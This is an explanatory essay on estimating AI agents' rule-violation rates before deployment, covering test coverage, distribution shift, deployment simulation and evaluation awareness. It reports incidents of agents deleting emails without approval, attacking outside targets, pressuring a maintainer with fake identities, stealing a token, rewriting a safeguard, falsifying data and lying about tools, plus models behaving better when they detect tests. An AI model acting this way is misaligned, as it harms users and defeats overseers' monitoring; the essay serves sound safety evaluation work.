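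Critics have long objected that tests reveal little about how a program will behave on untested inputs. Böhme quotes the computer scientist Rushby, who argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behavior is continuous, while a program may behave completely differently on two almost identical inputs. The Good-Turing estimate avoids this problem because it estimates only how often unseen situations will arise, not what the program will do in them. A branch of code that runs once in a trillion inputs could still contain a disastrous error, but random inputs would almost never reach it. That rarity offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the branch instead of choosing inputs at random.

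For the accounts agent, Böhme's ceiling of 0.4% is more than 130 times the bound the developer already has from the rule of three, which is 3 in 100,000. Both assume that future episodes come from the same mix as the test, and under that assumption the rule of three already allows for violations in unseen situations. The 0.4% is useful because it measures how much of the agent's work involves situations the test did not cover. If those situations became ten times as common after release, they would account for 4% of episodes.

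Böhme also gives formulas from ecology for estimating what further testing would achieve. The estimated number of unseen kinds is f₁²/(2f₂), which is 800 if the test contained 400 kinds that occurred once and 100 that occurred twice. Another 100,000 episodes should reveal about 315 of them and lower the unseen probability from 0.4% to 0.24%. Reducing it to 0.04% would take about 460,000 more episodes. The calculation treats the unseen kinds as equally likely, so it is too optimistic when some are much rarer. Ordinary testing is also an inefficient way to find unseen kinds, so a developer who suspects that a situation is missing should write a test for it.

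### How the choice of groups changes the estimate

The same 100,000 episodes can give almost any Good-Turing estimate, depending on how the developer sorts them. If every differently worded message counts as its own kind of situation, nearly all kinds occur only once and the estimate is close to 100%. With ten broad categories such as "billing" and "account closure", none is likely to occur only once, so the estimate would be zero. That would mean the test included every broad category. The agent could still break the rule in any of them, so reporting zero as the residual violation rate would be a serious mistake.

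Software testers can group inputs by the path each one takes through the code, which a tool can record, but language-model agents have no obvious equivalent. The developer has to choose features that could plausibly affect whether the agent breaks the rule, such as whether consent is missing or withdrawn, who is asking, and whether a tool has returned an error. Choosing them before the test prevents the developer from merging groups until the estimate looks good. Reporting the estimate for both a coarse and a fine grouping shows readers how much it depends on the choice.

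Generated tests can make the estimate misleadingly low. Suppose the 100,000 episodes came from 500 templates, with 200 episodes from each, and the developer treats each template as a kind of situation. Every kind occurs 200 times, so f₁ is zero however many situations the templates leave out. The developer should instead count the situations that appear in only one template and divide by 500. This works only if the templates are a random sample of real requests. If an employee made them up, the estimate describes what that employee is likely to write next, which may have little to do with what customers will ask.

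Many of the 40,000 unfamiliar episodes a year might be harmless, such as an invoice question that involves an unusual combination of tools. If the agent broke the deletion rule in 1 in 1,000 of them, they would produce 40 violations a year. Familiar situations may also be dangerous. The 27 direct requests for deletion add nothing to the Good-Turing estimate because the test has clearly covered that kind of request, yet the agent could be breaking the rule in up to 10.5% of such cases.

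## How to carry the bound over to deployment conditions

The accounts agent's bound of 3 violations in 100,000 episodes applies to the mix of requests in the test. In deployment, deletion decisions will be 50 times as common, occurring in 2% of episodes instead of 0.04%. If the agent still has a 1% chance of deleting without consent at each decision, it will commit about 2,000 violations in 10 million episodes, whereas the uncorrected bound allows at most 300.

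### The transfer rule

Suppose the developer sorts episodes into kinds of situation. Let t be the share of test episodes that belong to a given kind, d its share of deployment episodes, and q the chance that the agent commits a violation in an episode of that kind. Adding up over all kinds gives

test rate = Σ t q

deployment rate = Σ d q

The likelihood ratio d/t is how many times more probable the situation is in deployment than in the test. If d/t is at most W for every situation, each term in the second sum is at most W times the matching term in the first, so the deployment rate is at most W times the test rate.

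For kinds that never occur in the test, t is zero and no finite W exists. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that without further assumptions, it may be impossible to estimate the error rate in such cases. The cautious choice is to set q to 1, its highest possible value. If these kinds make up a share u of deployment, then

deployment rate ≤ W × test rate + u

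For the accounts agent, W is 50 if the kinds of deletion decision occur in the same proportions in deployment as in the test. The bound then rises from 3 to 150 violations per 100,000 episodes, or 15,000 a year.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived a rule of this kind for emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. They treat a mismatch as a loss of relevant tests. With W at 50, the accounts agent's 100,000 episodes count as only 2,000: the 40 with a deletion decision and 1,960 others.

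In the paper's numerical example, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.1%, but only six of them involve one particular kind of demand. If that kind grows from 0.2% of demands to 10.2%, the ratio is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, or to 4.0% by exact calculation. Another 300 clean tests of that kind lower the bound to 0.22%. The same remedy requires relatively few extra episodes for the accounts agent. If the developer added 1,960 clean episodes with deletion decisions resembling those in deployment, the bound would return to 3 in 100,000.

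*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests reweighting existing test results by how often each class of situation is expected to occur in use. This corrects the estimate when the test found failures. If the test found no failures, the estimate is zero whatever the weights, so the developer has to reweight the upper bounds instead of the counts.

### When the mix of deletion decisions also changes

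The figure of 15,000 is based on the assumption that only the number of deletion decisions changes. Suppose the company expects the 200,000 decisions a year to be distributed as follows.

| Situation, with no valid consent on record | Decisions in the test | Expected decisions a year | Times as frequent as in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks directly for deletion | 27 | 120,000 | 44 |
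| Customer hints at wanting to leave | 9 | 50,000 | 56 |
| Customer wrongly claims to have consented already | 3 | 18,000 | 60 |
| Customer consented but later withdrew consent | 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Merging two accounts would erase one of them | 0 | 2,000 | No limit |

W is now 100, and the untested merges add 0.02%, so the rule gives a bound of 0.32%, or 32,000 violations a year. This is too pessimistic, because 30,000 of those violations would have to involve customers who withdrew consent, and only 10,000 such decisions will occur. Solving Bishop and Povyakalo's exact version of the problem numerically gives about 17,000 violations in the four tested groups. Counting all 2,000 untested merges as violations brings the total to about 19,000.

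*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) uses a more lenient estimate for untested situations. After t tests of a class without a failure, it estimates the chance of failure as 1/(t + 2), so an untested class contributes half its frequency to the overall failure probability. That would reduce the merges' contribution to 1,000 violations, but purely by assumption. The formula gives the average chance of failure under a uniform prior, not a 95% limit.

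The expected frequencies are uncertain too. If the company's 2% figure comes from 20 deletion decisions in 1,000 past requests, the true share could plausibly be 3.1%, which would raise W from 50 to 77. More data can narrow this range fairly easily, because requests to leave are common enough to count in old customer records, and counting them doesn't require observing any violations.

### Changes that the ratio does not capture

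The transfer rule lets the frequency of each situation change, but the agent's chance of a violation in that situation must stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of outputs for each input unchanged. Many changes between test and deployment don't fit this definition.

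| What changes | Example for the accounts agent | What the old test still supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More customers ask to leave | A bound multiplied by W, plus the untested share |
| Tools and environment | Withdrawals of consent take ten minutes to reach the database | A bound for episodes that the delay cannot affect |
| Instructions | The company adds "close requests quickly" | No bound without evidence that the instruction makes no difference |
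| Task length | Episodes take 400 actions instead of 40 | A bound for episodes of the tested lengths |
| The agent | The developer switches to a newer language model | No bound without evidence that the models behave alike |

A developer could make the rule valid again by defining each situation to include the agent's instructions and tools. But a new instruction appears in every deployment episode and in none of the test episodes, so the untested share is 100% and the bound allows a violation in every episode. To get a useful bound, the developer must either test again or give a reason why the change cannot matter. An added instruction about spelling probably has little effect on deletions, but an instruction to close requests quickly could lead the agent to skip asking for consent.

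If each action in a longer task carries the same risk as before, episodes with ten times as many actions would have about ten times the violation rate, or 30 in 100,000 at the upper bound. However, the risk per action can rise during a long task. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task outgrows the window, the software often replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without it.

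The effects of shifts can also multiply. If deletion decisions become 50 times as common, and the share of them that occur in long conversations quadruples, then deletion decisions in long conversations become 200 times as common.

### The email agent

In February 2026, an agent of this kind deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment. She was using OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on the user's computer. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she says she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox", but on her much larger real inbox, the agent deleted and archived hundreds of emails without asking. She repeatedly told it to stop, and finally had to run to the computer to end the program.

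Yue says the size of the inbox triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. If so, the inputs, the task length and the instructions all changed together, and none of the weeks on the toy inbox tested that combination. Those weeks may also have been weak evidence about small inboxes. If she ran the agent once a day for 30 days, the exact upper bound on its violation rate was 9.5% per run.

The cause remains uncertain. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed one. The agent later wrote that it remembered her rule and had violated it. This reply is poor evidence against the compaction explanation, because her question had just restated the rule, which may not have been in the agent's context when it deleted the emails. The AI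 Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the account to Yue and reports only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

A single report cannot show how often OpenClaw agents ignore such instructions, since nobody has counted the inboxes they handled correctly. It also cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between the two inboxes. To isolate the effect of size, a developer could add harmless messages to the same test inbox until compaction occurs, then compare many runs just below that size with many just above it.

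### Why logs from an earlier agent provide little evidence

A company that replaces its agent may have millions of logged episodes from the old one. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how the new one would behave. "Off-policy" means the data came from a different action distribution from the new agent's.

The usual method gives each logged episode a weight, which is the likelihood ratio of its actions:

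w = ∏ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The product runs over all actions in the episode. The new agent's estimated violation rate is the average of wV, where V is 1 if the episode contains a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average if the tools and customers respond to each action as before and the old agent had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

An estimate that is right on average is little help when the action is rare. Suppose the old agent deleted without consent in 1 of 10,000 deletion decisions, the new one does so in 1 of 100, and, for simplicity, each decision is a separate record. A log of 40 decisions from the old agent has a 99.6% chance of containing no violations, which makes the estimate zero. If the log contains one, that record gets a weight of 100, and the estimate is 100/40, or 250%. Over many logs the estimates would average 1%, but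 no single log would give an estimate close to that.

If the old agent had no merge tool, the ratio for a merge would have a zero denominator, and collecting more logs would not help.

Long episodes cause trouble even when both agents take every action fairly often, because an episode's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its actions. Suppose an episode has 40 actions, each a choice between two acceptable options that the old agent chose equally often. If the new agent favors one option, the ratio for that option is above 1, and the product over 40 actions can be very large. Large weights shrink the effective number of episodes in the log, which is roughly the number of records divided by the average squared weight.

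| New agent's preference between the options | Average squared weight | What 100,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 4.8 | About 21,000 episodes |
| 70% to 30% | 379 | About 260 episodes |
| 80% to 20% | 220,000 | Less than one episode |

With a preference of 70% to 30%, fewer than 1% of the records carry more than half of the total weight. If none of those records contains a violation, the estimate will probably be too low.

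The developer could leave out the ratios for actions unrelated to deletion if those actions don't affect what happens later, but a differently worded reply can easily change whether a customer leaves. Old logs are more useful as a record of what customers ask for. They show how often each situation arises, and if the software saved the agent's state, the new agent can start from the same points.

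### Bounds that assume smooth change

The transfer rule treats every untested situation as a certain violation. A developer may instead want to argue that a slightly unfamiliar situation carries only a slightly higher risk. The mathematical form of this argument is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steeply a quantity can change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses it to bound the probability of a violation after conditions change:

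P(violation) ≤ α + Lδ

Here α is the violation probability under the original conditions, δ is the distance between the original and new conditions, and L is the largest increase in risk per unit of distance. Tomashevskiy sketches the proof, which requires both the environment's behavior and the safety cost to change smoothly with conditions.

The bound depends on the value of L, and tests alone can't establish an upper limit on L. Differences between tested conditions give only a lower limit, because the steepest change may lie between two tested points or beyond the last one. Suppose the accounts agent commits no violations in conversations of 20, 40 and 60 messages, so the measured increase in risk is zero. If compaction begins at 100 messages and removes the consent rule, the violation rate could still jump between the 99th message and the 100th. Yue's explanation of the email incident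 describes such a jump, and on her account a slope measured on small inboxes would have been zero.

For a shift in inputs, one version of the bound can be used without measuring L. Let δ be the share of probability that must move between kinds of situation to turn the test mix into the deployment mix. A violation probability lies between 0 and 1, so moving a share δ can raise the rate by at most δ, which makes L equal to 1. For the accounts agent, δ is 1.96%, the increase in the share of deletion decisions. The bound is about 1.963%, or 196,000 violations a year. This is 13 times the transfer rule's 15,000 because it includes a violation at every additional deletion decision.

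Tomashevskiy measures distance in a neural network's learned representation of traffic conditions, so L also depends on how the network scales that representation. The algorithm built around the bound doesn't use L. It records how large a change a simulated car has recovered from and tightens the restrictions on the car when it forecasts a larger one. In a simulation of merging traffic, the full method reduced the average violation rate in the 1,000 steps after a change from 6.9% to 4.4%. This result supports the method, but the experiment didn't test the bound itself.

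### Reusing evidence when the new setting seems no worse

Sometimes the developer has good reason to think deployment will be easier than the test. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) extends conservative Bayesian inference to this case. As before, the method uses the least favorable prior.

In one example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The claim is that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor starts with 80% confidence, for each season, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and with 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor holds this last belief because difficult scenarios, such as driving in rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

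Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 84.4% confidence in the claim from 200 clean summer scenarios alone, and about 89.9% from those plus 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper omits its proof for brevity and the earlier formula for a single setting gives 83% rather than 84.4% for the summer scenarios alone.

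The ratio of roughly eight to one is specific to this example and would change with the assessor's starting beliefs. The belief that summer is no worse is based on a list of known difficulties, so it could be wrong if summer brings a hazard that nobody has listed. The method assumes the car's software doesn't change, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

For the accounts agent, the "no worse" belief is false per episode, because deployment contains 50 times as many chances to break the rule. It might be defensible per deletion decision, if real customers state their wishes at least as clearly as the simulated ones. The old evidence would then be 40 decisions, so even counted in full it would add little to the 1,960 new ones needed to restore the original bound.

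### When the test is more permissive than deployment

In July 2026, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, misbehaved under conditions that differed from those of the released products. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, for 122 runs in total. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

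The overall rate of 8.2% does not describe any of the seven models, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models had clean records, but this is weak evidence because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. Nine clean runs of one model would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 28%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 recorded actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the usual error bars would make the rates look more precise than they are.

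AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, so their actions count as violations only if a rule can be implicit. The faulty prompts do not fully explain the behavior, because in other runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed.

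These results rule out a claim that Mythos 5 never takes such actions under any conditions, but they don't give a rate for customers' use of it. Under the transfer rule, the test's unusual permissiveness doesn't make 21% an upper limit. The test included no runs with the filters switched on, so those runs belong to the untested share. Ordinary use may also contain pressures that the challenge lacked, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts. Repeating the challenge with one change at a time (turning the filters on, correcting the prompt, adding an explicit prohibition) would show how much each condition contributed.

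## How to test on simulated deployment traffic

Reweighting a test to match deployment requires a list of situations and an estimate of how often each will arise. A developer who already runs a similar product can avoid much of this work by running the new agent on recorded conversations from that product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they compared forecasts made this way with how the company's models behaved after release.

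Suppose the accounts agent's developer has recordings from an older agent that handled the deployment mix of requests. Replaying 100,000 of them would give the new agent about 2,000 deletion decisions instead of 40. If it never broke the rule, the bound per decision would fall from 7.2% to 0.15%. The bound of 3 in 100,000 episodes would also apply directly to deployment, without the factor of 50.

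### From old conversations to a forecast

First, the researchers pick random user messages from a released model's recent traffic and keep each conversation up to and including that message. They call this part the prefix. Second, the new model writes the next response. Third, an automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking. Fourth, the researchers add any important discoveries to their list of categories, finalize the grading instructions for every category, and use the share of simulated responses in each category as the forecast. Fifth, after release, they apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

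The forecast is a rate per response, not per episode. If a typical customer sends the accounts agent five messages, a bound of 3 in 100,000 responses allows up to 15 violations in 100,000 episodes. The prefix also contains the old agent's actions. If the old agent always checked the consent record early in the conversation, the new agent starts after that check, so the replay can't show whether the new agent would have skipped it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but they were forecasting chatbot behavior, where a violation more often occurs within a single response.

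The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

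Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the model was already in use. The researchers registered a set of predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they could not have influenced the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI usually tests these categories with Challenging Prompts, real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. For categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The gap is smaller across all 27 comparisons, where deployment simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. A developer can't know before release which categories will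 change that much, so the 92% applies only to cases that can be identified afterward.

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. OpenAI had chosen the prompts for their difficulty, but none of the four models gave an unsafe response to the ones about extremist content, so the test predicted no change each time. In real traffic, the violation rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. At GPT-5.4's rate, 10 million responses would include about 460 violations.

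The forecast rates in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were usually close to the actual rates. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is partly because some categories are hundreds of times as common as others and tend to remain so from one model to the next.

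A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that deployment simulation would beat this baseline, but the GPT-5.4 results did not support the prediction. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). When they compared errors as ratios, simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. Simulation therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, and otherwise mainly adds noise and bias.

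Simulation beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating the result as confirmation. Before the corrections, simulation won in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006).

The table shows six of the 20 categories, including some of the best and worst forecasts. All rates are per 100,000 responses.

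| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts it believes are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a web search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have discovered it before that release. For GPT-5.4, though, their simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer. It instead became about three times as common. The predicted rate was 170 cases per 10 million responses, and the actual rate was about 3,500, or 21 times the prediction.

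### Where the large errors came from

A forecast can fail because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. To separate the two, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. The ratio of forecast to actual rate is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate)

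The ratio of the rate on old prefixes to the rate on new prefixes measures the effect of the change in conversations. The ratio of the replayed rate to the actual rate measures the effect of the simulated environment, because the model and the conversations are the same in both.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that their software for sampling responses differed from the real product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. It also means that a replay of real conversations can be badly wrong even when the conversations are representative.

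The accounts agent's developer can run the same check before release by replaying the old agent's real conversations in the simulator, with the old agent responding again. If the old agent sent the wrong form in 1% of the real conversations but only 0.1% of the replayed ones, a replay of the new agent with no violations is weak evidence until the developer improves the simulator.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

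Replaying a conversation is harder when the agent uses tools. The accounts agent can't work on the live customer database during a test, because the test could cause the deletions it is meant to predict. Restoring the database to its exact state at each moment of every old conversation may be impractical.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 recorded tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. When the agent issued a command, a second language model simulated the tool by writing a result that the real tool might have returned. The researchers gave this simulator the original recording, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. The simulator could run some commands for real in the copied code. It could also repeat failures from the original task,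 such as a lost connection, which matters because unexpected tool errors often lead agents to misbehave.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge two continuations of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that can't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. This judge picked it in 11.6% of comparisons without the additional resources and in 49.5% with all of them.

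That is close to the ideal 50%, but the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, so a different judge might detect other flaws. The score is also an average over whole tasks. A simulator could produce thousands of convincing file listings and still mishandle the few results that could lead an agent to break a rule. For the accounts agent, it might invent consent records in which no customer has ever withdrawn consent.

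OpenAI has since used the method before releasing other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the judge picked the original in 52.5% of comparisons. It also reports significant biases in some estimates for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the judge took the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of Astra's comparisons.

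A monitor rated each result from 0 to 4 for severity. Level 3 means the agent did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at this level, a rate of 0.063%, and Sol received 73. Neither received a flag at level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the rule of three would put the upper limit on each model's level-4 rate at 5.5 in 100,000. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to reveal misbehavior, so Astra's lower count could partly reflect missed cases.

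The replay found problems that narrower tests had not. In one of the narrower tests, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked its action, and in another it never attacked servers that OpenAI had planted as bait. But in one replayed task, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked the deployment of unreviewed code. OpenAI cautions that Astra would not necessarily respect every limit on its authority just because it never attacked the planted servers.

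### Why a recognizable test weakens a clean result

An agent may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, and most traditional tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as ordinary use or evaluation. The copies labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only about 5% of real or simulated traffic. Their reasoning often mentioned the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

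These figures show what the model can recognize when asked. To see whether it thought about tests while working, monitors searched its written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

| Source of transcripts | Labeled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
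|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

To see how much recognition could matter, suppose an agent never breaks a rule in episodes that it takes for a test, and breaks it with probability p in the others. Recognizing a share a of the test episodes then weakens the bound as much as a monitor that misses a share a of violations, so n clean episodes give a 95% bound of about

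p = 3 / (n(1 − a))

If the accounts agent recognized 5% of its 100,000 test episodes as tests, the upper bound on its violation rate would hardly change. If it recognized 99%, only the other 1,000 episodes would count, and the bound would rise from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, or up to 30,000 violations in 10 million episodes. If it recognized all of them, the test would give no bound.

The agent can sometimes suspect that simulated traffic is a test, as long as it suspects this equally often in the same situations in deployment. Its caution then affects the violation rates in simulation and deployment alike. Matching the average rate of suspicion doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the simulated consent database returns records in an odd format, and the agent sees them only at deletion decisions, which make up 2% of episodes. The agent could recognize every episode that mattered as a test, and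 its overall rate of suspicion would still be only 2%.

In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter asked whether remarks about evaluation cluster in the scenarios that matter most for safety. Someone replied that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, tend to trigger these remarks in both real and simulated use. They attributed the lower rate of remarks in simulations without simulated tools to there being fewer such surprises. If so, the rate is low partly because the simulation leaves out difficult moments.

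Awareness of being evaluated was also higher in Astra's replayed coding tasks than in the chatbot study. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings. OpenAI gives less weight to the gap between the replays and the recordings because several models produced the recordings, and it reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in real and simulated use. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol.

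### Whether awareness changes behavior

Awareness matters for the bound only if it changes what the agent does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Experiments that change only what a model believes about its situation provide more direct evidence of this effect.

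*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. The measured bias fell greatly in almost all the models. This shows that models can behave better when told they are being tested. It also suggests that they were not already treating the original prompts as tests, because otherwise the added sentence would have made little difference.

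The accounts agent's developer can't learn much from that sentence, since the agent has no recorded violations for it to reduce. Telling the agent that it is not being evaluated is more useful. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model built to display a certain marker more often when it takes a prompt for an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. If the accounts agent started deleting accounts without consent after reading "this is not an evaluation", its earlier clean record would be weak evidence of compliance. If it still deleted none, the record would be more credible, although the agent might not believe the statement.

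If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activations. In the best layer of every model, a random real conversation scored as more deployment-like than a random question from an honesty test more than 70% of the time. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the honesty test, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses would show it. Shifting the activations toward the "evaluation" end of the scale made three of the models mention evaluations more often, though.

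The probe may partly detect differences in topic and style between real conversations and test questions. Heidari and colleagues also did not measure whether the models broke more rules when they failed to recognize a test. Their result mainly limits what a developer can conclude when a model rarely says it is being tested, as in OpenAI's simulated traffic, where the rate was 0.007%.

A model can behave better under observation without having a hidden plan. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, became better at detecting signs of an evaluation. In one open model, artificially strengthening features related to sycophancy increased this awareness about as much as strengthening features related to scheming. Whether sycophancy or scheming explains the better behavior matters for predicting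 what else the model might do, but in both cases a test that finds no violations overstates the model's reliability.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which a simulated internet connection appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit prohibition, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra frequently considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the results would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI is running further experiments to find out whether this was the case.

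Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra rarely misbehaved in its tests. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of all samples across Apollo's tests. Given these mentions and its three days of access to Astra, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

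### Failures too rare or too new for old traffic

Even a perfectly realistic simulation is a finite sample, so it can miss rare violations. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 10 million messages would contain about 50 cases.

Auditing real traffic after release has a similar limit. The audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out any new kind with a rate above about 2.9 in 100,000, if the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times. Their main evidence for that assumption is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

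They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million has only a 9.5% chance of containing it. They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for the oversampling. This works only if the old conversations can provoke the failure.

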